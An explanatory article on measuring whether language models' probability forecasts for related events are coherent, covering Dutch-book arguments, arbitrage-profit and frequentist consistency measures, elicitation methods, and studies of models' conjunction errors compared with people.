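# Testing whether AI models give coherent probabilities for events that depend on one another

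## What does it mean for the probabilities of several events to be coherent?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to produce new text. People increasingly ask these programs how likely events are, such as a recession next year, a fall in a share price, or the success of a treatment. The obvious way to judge the probability a model gives is to wait and see what happens.

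Asking a model about several events lets us check whether its probabilities are coherent without waiting to see what happens. A set of probabilities is *coherent* when at least one probability distribution could produce all of them. A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among all the ways things could turn out. Many papers on language models call coherence "consistency". Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to a recession and a 35% probability to a recession together with a market fall. No distribution could produce both numbers, because every year with a recession and a market fall is a year with a recession.

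Coherence is a weak requirement, because a model's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be far from the truth.

### Judging forecasts of single events

The *marginal probability* of an event, written P(A), is the probability of that event taken alone. One outcome is little evidence of whether a forecast was good, since a 30% chance of a recession is consistent with a recession happening or not happening. Researchers therefore pool many forecasts. A forecaster has good *calibration* when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

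Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Tests of forecasters therefore usually also use the *Brier score*. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of forecasting questions for people and models, defines it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.30 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, while an uninformed forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way.

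The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If an event has a 30% chance, reporting 0.30 gives an average score of 0.21. Reporting either 0.50 or 0.10 raises the average to 0.25.

### Two events in one table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three axioms that probabilities must satisfy. No probability is below zero. A statement that has to be true has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. It follows from these axioms, for example, that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, and that an event cannot be more probable than another event that it guarantees.

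As an invented example, let R be a recession next year, with P(R) = 0.30, and M a fall in the stock market over the same year, with P(M) = 0.40. The *joint probability*, the probability that both happen, is P(R and M) = 0.25. In a table of the four possible outcomes, the rows and columns must add up, so these three numbers determine every other probability involving R and M.

| | Market falls (M) | Market does not fall | Total |
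|---|---|---|---|
| Recession (R) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| No recession | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The marginal probabilities stand in the margins, which is where they get their name. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another happens, and the table yields it by division:

P(M given R) = P(R and M) / P(R) = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83

P(M given not R) = 0.15 / 0.70 ≈ 0.21

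A market fall is very likely given a recession, but P(R given M) is only 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63, so there is still a substantial chance of no recession if the market falls. Neither conditional probability implies that one event causes the other.

Two events are *dependent* when learning that one happened changes the probability of the other. News of a recession lifts the probability of a market fall from 0.40 to 0.83, which is strong dependence. Had the events been independent, the joint probability would have been the product of the marginals, 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. The excess over that product, scaled by how variable the two events are, gives their correlation:

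(0.25 − 0.12) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 0.58

Karger and colleagues use nearly the same pair of events to explain why half of their initial set of 1,000 questions for models combined two events. Whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reaches a record high is probably unrelated to whether Spain wins the next World Cup, but it is closely related to whether the United States enters a recession. For each pair, they ask the forecaster for the probability of each of the four combinations, which fills in the inside of the table.

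The marginal probabilities of a recession, P(R) = 0.30, and a market fall, P(M) = 0.40, limit the joint probability but do not determine it. The joint probability cannot exceed either marginal, so it is at most 0.30, a value it reaches if every recession brings a market fall. It also cannot be less than P(R) + P(M) − 1, because two events whose probabilities sum to more than 1 must overlap. Here that expression is negative, so the lower limit is 0, reached if recessions and market falls never coincide. Any joint probability from 0 to 0.30 is therefore coherent, and the correlation can be anywhere from about −0.53 to 0.80. If the marginals were 0.7 and 0.8, the joint probability would have a narrower range, from 0.5 to 0.7. Choosing a value within the range requires knowledge of how recessions and markets move together, which the marginals do not provide.

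### Three forecasters with the same marginals

Three forecasters, Ana, Ben and Carla, all give the recession a probability of 0.30 and the market fall 0.40. They differ only in the probability they give to both happening. Ben multiplies the two numbers, as if the events did not affect one another. A joint forecast made this way is called the *independence baseline*. In this example, we assume the table above gives the true probabilities.

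| | P(R and M) | Implied P(M given R) | Implied P(R without M) | Coherent? | Right about the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.18 | Yes | No |
| Carla | 0.35 | 1.17 | −0.05 | No | No |

Ben's probabilities are coherent, even though they imply that recessions have no effect on stock markets. Carla's are incoherent because a recession without a market fall would need a probability below zero.

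If 1,000 cases like this one produced 300 recessions, 400 market falls and 250 cases of both, all three forecasters would pass a calibration test on single events, because they gave recessions a probability of 0.30 and market falls 0.40. Their Brier scores would also be the same, averaging 0.21 on recessions and 0.24 on market falls, because they gave identical answers to those questions. Only a question about both events can distinguish the forecasters. Ben's forecasts imply 120 cases of both and Carla's imply 350, compared with the 250 that occurred.

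Carla's 0.35 is also closer to the true 0.25 than Ben's 0.12 is, so she is more accurate on this question even though her probabilities are incoherent. As soon as she gives her three numbers, anyone can tell from them that she has made an error, whereas showing that Ben is wrong takes data on recessions and markets.

The same gap exists in automated systems that act on a model's probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, give the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the evidence supporting a claim but, when asked the negative question, assigns 0.6 to the evidence not supporting it. What the system does then depends on how the question is worded. A calibration test that uses only the positive wording would miss this contradiction because it never elicits the 0.6. A test that uses both wordings would detect a consistent bias towards "yes", because the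 average probabilities for the two wordings would sum to more than 1, while the outcomes sum to exactly 1. It would still miss contradictions that cancel out in the average, where the two probabilities sum to more than 1 in some cases and less than 1 in others.

### De Finetti's theorem

Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.30 should regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and should be willing to buy or sell at that price. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that makes them lose money whatever happens. Probabilities are coherent if no Dutch book can be made from them.

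A bettor with no opinion about the economy can make a guaranteed profit from Carla. The bettor sells her a "recession and market fall" ticket for 35 cents and buys a "recession" ticket from her for 30 cents, which leaves the bettor 5 cents ahead. If no recession comes, both tickets are worthless and the bettor keeps the 5 cents. If both events happen, each side owes the other $1 and the bettor still keeps the 5 cents. If a recession comes without a market fall, Carla owes the bettor $1 and receives nothing.

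The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this form of the theorem. When probabilities break an axiom, as Carla's do, there is a recipe for the bets that make a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against Ben, because his probabilities come from a distribution (0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42 in the four cells). Under that distribution, every bet at his prices has an expected value of zero, and so does any package of such bets. A package that won in all four cells would have an expected value above zero, so no such package exists.

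Ben can still lose money. A bettor who knows that recessions and market falls tend to happen together will buy the joint ticket from him for 12 cents when it is worth 25 cents, and gain 13 cents on average. But that bettor needs to know something about the world, and still loses the 12 cents three times out of four.

Philosophers have argued for decades over what a Dutch book proves about the person who would lose the bets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the "sure loss" arises only if somebody places and settles the bets. Carla could decline to bet, and a careless bettor who took the opposite side of the same bets would give her a sure gain. The dispute is mainly about whether incoherent beliefs are irrational. The theorem is still useful for testing a language model, because a tester can check whether any probability distribution fits the model's answers by searching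 for bets that guarantee a profit against them. The size of that profit can then serve as a measure of incoherence.

Andrews and Sarkar give some cautions about that use. Coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not reflect anything one would want to call its beliefs. It also doesn't show that the responses are accurate, since a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The result also depends on which events the tester asks about. If Carla had been asked only for P(R) and P(M), she would have passed, as would anyone, because any two marginal probabilities for logically unrelated events fit some joint distribution.

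### Three ways to read a probability from a model

Ana presumably has one opinion about how likely a recession is. For a language model, a tester might record at least three different quantities as P(R), and their values can differ.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for a *stated number*, such as "30%". This works with any model, but the numbers can be coarse. Li and colleagues found only eight distinct values in 960 answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05.

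A tester can also use the *probability of an answer token*. Models write text in small pieces called tokens, and before writing each one they compute a probability for every possible next token. The tester can ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability that the reply starts with "yes". Companies that sell access to their best models often do not reveal these probabilities, which also depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, held each answer fixed, and measured its token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

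The remaining method, the *share of repeated samples*, asks the model the same question many times, draws each answer at random from its token probabilities, and counts how often it says "yes". This needs no special access, but it takes many calls. It also assumes that the spread of answers reflects the model's uncertainty, which is often false. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to answer A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. It answered A in all 200 calls, yet correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution. They found that models from five other families similarly concentrated on favoured answers when asked for random numbers.

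Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small open model to flip a coin that the prompt described as landing heads with probability 0.005. The model gave heads a token probability of 0.678, so the error was present before any sampling took place.

The best method depends on what it is used for. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared all three on the same multiple-choice questions, using 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the share of ten repeated samples and then stated percentages. Those figures measure confidence that an answer is correct, which is slightly different from a forecast of an event, and the advantage of token probabilities disappeared when the models had to write their answers freely. Li and colleagues found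 that stated numbers were more coherent than token probabilities for Qwen3.8-27B. They asked whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not, so the two probabilities should sum to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 on average for token probabilities and by 0.122 for stated numbers. On average, the token probabilities summed to less than 1 and the stated numbers to more. The amount of incoherence measured in a model therefore always depends partly on how its probabilities are obtained.

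The rest of the *elicitation*, meaning the wording, what else is in the prompt and whether the questions are asked separately or together, also matters because some arrangements guarantee coherence by arithmetic. If each of 100 runs answers both the recession question and the market question, the counts form a two-by-two table, and the shares calculated from it always satisfy the probability axioms. A model that answers "no" every time to the recession, to the market fall and to the two together gets shares of 0, 0 and 0, which are coherent but useless to a planner. Andrews and Sarkar avoid guaranteeing coherence in their standard set-up by sending each question to a fresh session with no access to the other questions or answers, much as a deployed model receives questions from users who share no context. They also require the model to state its probability to four decimal places.

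## How can incoherence be measured without knowing what happens?

The simplest measure of incoherence is a *residual*, the gap between the probability a model gives an event and the probability that its other answers imply for that event under the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.50 and, in a separate session, gives its negation 0.60. The second answer implies a probability of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 for the event, so the residual is 0.10. The calculation does not use the outcome, so a tester can do it today for a question about 2050.

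Residuals are hard to compare, though. Another model might give an event 0.89 and its negation 0.01. The negation then implies 0.99 for the event, so the residual is again 0.10 in size. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use these two pairs of numbers to argue against measuring incoherence by plain differences. Few decisions would depend on whether an event's probability is 0.50 or 0.40. But moving from 0.99 to 0.89 raises the chance that the event doesn't happen from 1% to 11%, which makes a fair premium for insurance against that outcome eleven times higher.

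Residuals also have no common scale, because they come from different kinds of rule, some with sums and some with products. Carla gave a recession a probability of 0.30 and a recession together with a market fall 0.35. Her second probability is over the limit set by the first, but it breaks no equation. Expressing all these contradictions as bets puts them in the same unit.

### The arbitrage profit

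Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the *arbitrage profit*, the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against a set of stated probabilities. The calculation starts with the *atoms*, the most specific outcomes that the events distinguish. For a recession (R), a market fall (M) and the two together, the atoms are the four cells of the earlier two-by-two table. An *incidence matrix* then marks each event with a one in the atoms where it happens and a zero where it doesn't. The last column here adds Carla's probabilities, which serve as prices for bets on the events.

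| | Both | Recession only | Market fall only | Neither | Carla's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| M | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| R and M | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The bettor chooses a stake for each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. A stake b at price p earns b × (1 − p) if the event happens and loses b × p if it does not. Adding up the bets in each column gives the bettor's result on that atom, and the lowest of these results is the profit the bettor can count on. The arbitrage profit is the highest such guarantee over all possible stakes:

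maximum over stakes b of [ minimum over atoms j of Σᵢ bᵢ(aᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here aᵢⱼ is the matrix entry for event i and atom j. The limit on total stakes keeps the answer finite, because without it a bettor with a sure profit could double that profit by doubling every bet. The problem is a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that ordinary software solves exactly.

The bettor's best plan against Carla is to repeat the earlier Dutch book at half the size, buying half a recession ticket for 15 cents and selling half a joint ticket for 17.5 cents. This uses up the total stake of 1 and leaves the bettor 2.5 cents ahead, so Carla loses at least 0.025 per unit staked, whatever happens. Against Ana and Ben, the most the bettor can guarantee is zero, by not betting.

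The arbitrage profit also measures how far a set of answers is from being coherent. It equals the smallest limit on how far each answer may move, up or down, that still allows the whole set to become coherent. Carla's answers become coherent if her 0.30 rises to 0.325 and her 0.35 falls to 0.325, a change of 0.025 each. A smaller limit would not close the 0.05 gap between them. Her 0.30 was correct to begin with, so moving to the nearest coherent forecast can make an individual answer less accurate.

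Andrews and Sarkar prove the link between bets and distances in an appendix, and Dragonevskiy (2026) gives a short version in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, crediting the result to earlier work. Suppose an opponent picks a probability distribution over the atoms to minimize the bettor's expected gain. For any given bets, the opponent can't push that expected gain below the bettor's gain in the worst single atom, since an average is never below its lowest component. By a standard theorem about such contests, the result is the same if the opponent has to choose first. The bettor's best reply is then to put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under the opponent's distribution, and the expected gain is the size of that gap. So the opponent picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, which is the coherent forecast nearest to the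 stated prices.

Andrews and Sarkar's own example concerns a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. They divide the possible returns into four bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1, and ask about all 14 events that these bins can form, excluding the impossible and certain events. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whichever bin the return falls in, so the bettor always keeps about 0.011.

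The residual in that example is 0.0334, and the profit is a third of it because three answers share the correction. When a model breaks only one equation, a residual of 0.10 gives a profit of 0.05 if the equation links two answers and 0.025 if it links four. The arbitrage profit also has the same weakness as plain differences. For an event and its negation, it is half the residual, as Dragonevskiy notes, so the pair 0.50 and 0.60 scores 0.05, and so does the pair 0.89 and 0.01.

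Arbitrage profit has the advantage of detecting any incoherence in a set of answers. If the profit is zero, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that some probability distribution fits all the answers, so no further coherence test on them could find a fault, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. A list of separate checks can miss incoherence. Suppose three candidates compete for one seat and a model gives each a 0.50 chance. A check on any two would pass, since their probabilities sum to 1, but all three sum to 1.50. The linear program finds a profit of about 0.17 per unit staked, from selling a third of a ticket on each.

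A complete check for coherence takes much more computation as events are added. Twenty logically unrelated events have more than a million atoms, and Dragonevskiy cites the result that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Andrews and Sarkar keep the problem small by using only four trading days, which gives 4⁴ = 256 atoms.

### A market whose prices move

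Paleka and colleagues also measure incoherence by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but they treat a model's probabilities as the opening prices of a *logarithmic market maker*, an automated trader that adjusts its price with every trade. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to q gains log(q/p) if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not, using natural logarithms. Any single bet therefore loses money under one of the two outcomes. The measure is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee by setting new prices for all the related questions at once.

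For an event with answer x and its negation with answer y, the profit is

−2 log( √(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y) )

If the model answers 0.50 for the event and 0.60 for its negation, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and the profit is about 0.010. The bettor earns this by moving the event to about 0.45 and the negation to about 0.55. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.107 on the event's market and gains 0.117 on the negation's. If it does not happen, the bettor gains on the event's market and loses on the negation's, again making about 0.010 overall.

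Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 give a profit of 0.057, nearly six times as much, because the logarithm depends on ratios and a small change near zero is a large proportional change. Small inconsistencies give almost no profit. For example, 0.50 and 0.51 give 0.0001.

The same method covers conditional questions. A bet on a market fall given a recession is void if there is no recession, so it neither makes nor loses money. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.30 to a recession, 0.50 to a market fall given a recession, and 0.25 to both. The product of the first two should equal the third, but it is 0.15, and the guaranteed profit is about 0.016.

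Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly the profit available when a forecaster gives the Republican and Democratic candidates a combined 110% chance of winning an American presidential election. Carla's 0.35 and 0.30 would not count as a violation, because they give a profit of only about 0.003, even though no probability distribution could produce them. The number of violations therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and a low count does not mean that a model's answers are strictly coherent.

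### Allowing for chance

The other measure from Paleka and colleagues, which they call *frequentist*, compares a contradiction with the amount that chance alone might produce. Imagine a forecaster with an excellent simulation of the world, who runs it 400 times for each question and reports the share of runs in which the event happened. Because each question gets its own runs, the answers will disagree slightly by luck. For an event and its negation, the measure is

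|x + y − 1| / √( x(1 − x) + y(1 − y) + 0.001 )

The numerator is the residual. The square root reflects how much the two answers would vary by chance, which is most for probabilities near one half and least near 0 or 1. The added 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model answers with complete certainty. A score above 0.129 counts as a violation, and the imaginary forecaster would exceed it about once in a hundred tests. The number of runs, 400, is a convention that sets how strict the test is. Paleka and colleagues chose that number to match their other threshold and did not estimate how much any real model's answers vary.

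The measures compare as follows for an event and its negation.

| Answers | Residual | Arbitrage profit per unit staked | Logarithmic-market profit | Frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

### Ten checks

Paleka and colleagues apply both of their measures to ten rules, each of which needs between two and four answers from the forecaster.

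| Check | What coherence requires |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), where A and B are the same event in different words |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A guarantees B |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) and at most 1 |
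| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

The Consequence, And and Or checks only set limits on the probabilities, so a forecaster can be quite wrong and still pass, as Ben does on the And check. The other seven checks are equations, which allow no deviation beyond the tolerance for noise.

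Paleka and colleagues collected some questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets and generated others from news articles and lists of topics. GPT-4o wrote the negations and combinations. A language model also scored pairs of questions for relevance, to avoid combining unrelated ones, such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. The forecaster then received each question separately. Both this study and Andrews and Sarkar's found incoherence across the range of models they tested.

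### What the measures miss or distort

An arbitrage profit is hard to interpret without the list of events used to calculate it. Adding an event can never lower the profit, because the bettor can ignore the new event and repeat the old bets. A model that answers 50 linked questions may therefore score worse than one that answers 14, even if it is no more prone to inconsistency. A fair comparison uses the same events for every model. Andrews and Sarkar also tested the effect of richer links between events by keeping the number of events at eight and varying only how tightly the rules of probability constrained them.

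Variation between runs also raises the score. If a model says 48% on one run and 50% on another, some of its contradictions are due to chance. These don't cancel out over many questions because the profit is never negative, so a model whose answers scatter evenly around coherent values still gets a positive average profit. Averaging the answers across runs before computing the profit removes some of this effect. Andrews and Sarkar found that this helped only modestly for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

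Changes in a model's probabilities caused by rewording a question are harder to classify, and separating them from persistent incoherence requires a separate test design. Andrews would count them as violations because a paraphrase does not change the event. But he advises testers to give the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

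A model can appear incoherent because the test is faulty. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, the question's title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its detailed criteria allow a landing up to the end of 2030 and also require a walk on the surface. If a question about the negation left out either detail, sensible answers to the two questions could sum to more or less than 1. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o reject faulty questions and faulty combinations of questions, which reduces such errors but doesn't rule them out. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem by building their events from numerical ranges, but this limits their test to one subject.

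Errors can also arise in reading a model's answers. Dragonevskiy measured token probabilities in small open models with questions in Russian and English. In one format, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted the results, and he discarded the run. Comparing the same question across formats exposed the mistake. A large arbitrage profit is therefore a reason to check the test as well as the model.

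The most serious limitation is that uninformative answers can be coherent. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. By the rules in the table, this forecaster also passes Consequence, AndOr, And and Or, and fails only But, Cond and CondCond. The forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% can pass all ten checks.

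Dragonevskiy found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Its median arbitrage profit was 0.0001 on his main set of questions, but nearly all its answers were close to 0 or 1. On his added measure of informativeness, which is 0 for an answer of 50% and 1 for complete certainty, the model scored close to 1 almost everywhere. The arbitrage profit alone could not show whether the model's coherence was well founded. Before outcomes are known, a tester can at least report how extreme the answers are and whether the model is less sure about invented facts than about real ones. SmolLM3-3B, another small model in the study, was less sure about the invented facts.

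### Do models have degrees of belief to test?

The rules of probability are usually presented as rules for degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, but it is not obvious that a language model has any. As Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?*, a model's internal probabilities apply to tokens and describe how a text is likely to continue, while a degree of belief applies to a proposition, such as the claim that there will be a recession.

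In their view, there is also no reason to expect a model that has only learned to predict text to be coherent. People contradict one another in the text it learns from, so a model that imitates them accurately may answer "yes" with a probability above one half both to a claim and to its negation.

Hofweber and colleagues think both problems can be solved for some models. They define a model's credence in a claim by asking "Is it the case that…?" and dividing the total probability of answers that agree by the total probability of answers that agree or disagree. They hold that coherence rules apply once developers train the model further to be truthful, because incoherent credences are a poor way to aim at the truth. For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 that an event will happen and 0.60 that it won't. Changing these to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the sum of the two Brier scores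 by 0.005 whether or not the event happens.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more sceptical. They consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt that current methods would measure them correctly. A stated number is one random draw from several the model might have given. The share of repeated samples that give an answer depends on settings the user chooses. Token probabilities change when the question is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. Keeling and Street also reject a definition much like the one from Hofweber and colleagues. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, they see no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of confidence. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude hedged answers, which they treat as comments on the model's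 own certainty. Keeling and Street consider this exclusion arbitrary because "probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim.

Researchers can test coherence without settling this dispute, because coherence is a property of a model's responses, and people rely on those responses whatever produces them. A planner who receives Carla's numbers from a model knows that at least one of them is wrong. Keeling and Street describe a reading on which researchers elicit useful probabilities from models and make no claim about credences. They reject it as an account of what most researchers mean, because many say they want to train models that are honest about their own confidence. That reading is enough for a planner, but it does not justify concluding that a model is irrational or holds contradictory beliefs.

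*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that coherence can be a matter of degree. Developers do not explicitly train language models to keep their probabilities coherent, and the study found little exact coherence of the kind it tested. It treats approximate coherence as enough for the theory to be useful, and departures from it as something to investigate.

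Recent evidence suggests that attributing beliefs to AI models has some predictive value. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers inferred a single degree of belief for each case from the answers to one kind of prompt, then used it to predict the answers to the other kind. For highly capable models, these predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the inferred belief, especially for the highly capable models.

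This weakens the worry that a stated probability is only a product of its prompt. But each case had just one unknown, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, so the study did not test whether beliefs about different events fit together. A model could consistently give a probability of 0.30 for a recession and 0.35 for a recession with a market fall.

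## Do models obey the simplest rules of probability?

The simplest of the ten checks described above involve only one or two events. They cover an event and its negation, two events both happening (a *conjunction*), at least one of two events happening (a *disjunction*), and one event guaranteeing another.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an early test of whether language models obey such rules, using a method from research on people. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, all long since superseded, on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "cloudy" and "stormy", and half concerned politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. They prompted the models to give only a number, so the models could not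 reason in writing first.

Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight *identities*, which are sums that come to zero for any coherent forecaster. Two of them are:

Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

These are the AndOr and But checks described earlier, written as residuals. The average deviation depended on how many more plus signs than minus signs an identity had. It was near zero for identities with two of each, such as Z₁, above zero for those with one more plus than minus, such as Z₃, and higher still for those with two more. People show the same pattern. The larger model in each family deviated less, but no model was coherent.

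Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times, sampling every token from the probabilities the model computed. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, so a graph of the variance against the mean is an inverted U, as it is for people.

### A pull towards the middle

Zhu and Griffiths explain these patterns with the *Bayesian Sampler*, a model of human judgement that Zhu had developed with the psychologists Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater. It supposes that people judge an event by imagining N cases and counting how often the event happens. A small count is unreliable, since someone who imagines three years without a recession should not conclude that recessions are impossible. People therefore combine the count with a prior expectation centred on one half. The strength of that expectation, β, works like adding β imagined cases in which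 the event happens and β in which it does not. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. An answer of 0.50 stays where it is, and every other answer moves towards it. The recession (R) and market fall (M) from the earlier example then give these averages:

| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
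| R | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| M | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| R and M | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| R or M | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| M and not R | 0.15 | 0.22 |

For Z₁, the answers give 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.30 − 0.46 = 0. For Z₃, they give 0.34 + 0.22 − 0.46 = 0.10. The underlying probabilities are coherent, so they contribute zero to each sum, even after being multiplied by 0.8. Any remainder comes from the 0.1 added to each answer. These additions cancel in Z₁, which has two plus signs and two minus signs, but Z₃ has one extra plus sign, so 0.10 is left over. An identity with two extra plus signs would be off by 0.20.

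A check on negations cannot detect this bias. By the same arithmetic, the average answer for "no recession" would be 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.1 = 0.66, which sums to exactly 1 with the 0.34 for a recession. A uniform pull also keeps the averages in order, so it does not by itself make a conjunction look more likely than its parts. The Bayesian Sampler produces that error through a further assumption that people imagine fewer cases for conjunctions and disjunctions, as Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills explain in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026). If N falls to 2 for "R and M", the average answer for that conjunction rises to 0.375, above the 0.34 for R.

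The formula fits the pattern of deviations, but that is weak evidence that language models do anything like sampling. The psychologists Fintan Costello and Paul Watts offer a rival account, in which people misread some of their samples and have no prior expectation. If they misread one in ten, the average answer is again 0.8θ + 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data do not distinguish between the two accounts. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because, under some simplifying assumptions, predicting the next word amounts to a form of Bayesian inference. The inverted U doesn't show that models sample either. Answers must lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot vary much if their average is close to 0 or 1, whatever produces them.

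Ku, Campbell and colleagues, including Zhu and Griffiths, discuss the 2024 results in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). They warn that such failures may reflect the wording or the test method rather than a lack of underlying ability.

### GPT-5 and 553 people

The best-known human error on these rules is the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in 1983 with a description of Linda. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People tended to rate "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", which can't be right because the first statement is true only if the second is.

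Imannezhad and colleagues looked for this fallacy and related errors in GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. They compared it with 553 Americans from an earlier study, run shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had given 78 probabilities, such as the probability that Donald Trump would win Ohio, that he would win both Ohio and Missouri, or that he would win one or the other. The researchers ran one GPT-5 session for each person, telling the model to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state, and as if the election result were still unknown.

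| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between 1 and the sum for Trump and Biden winning the same state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Conjunctions rated likelier than at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Disjunctions rated less likely than at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those conjunction errors in which the conjunction exceeded both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |

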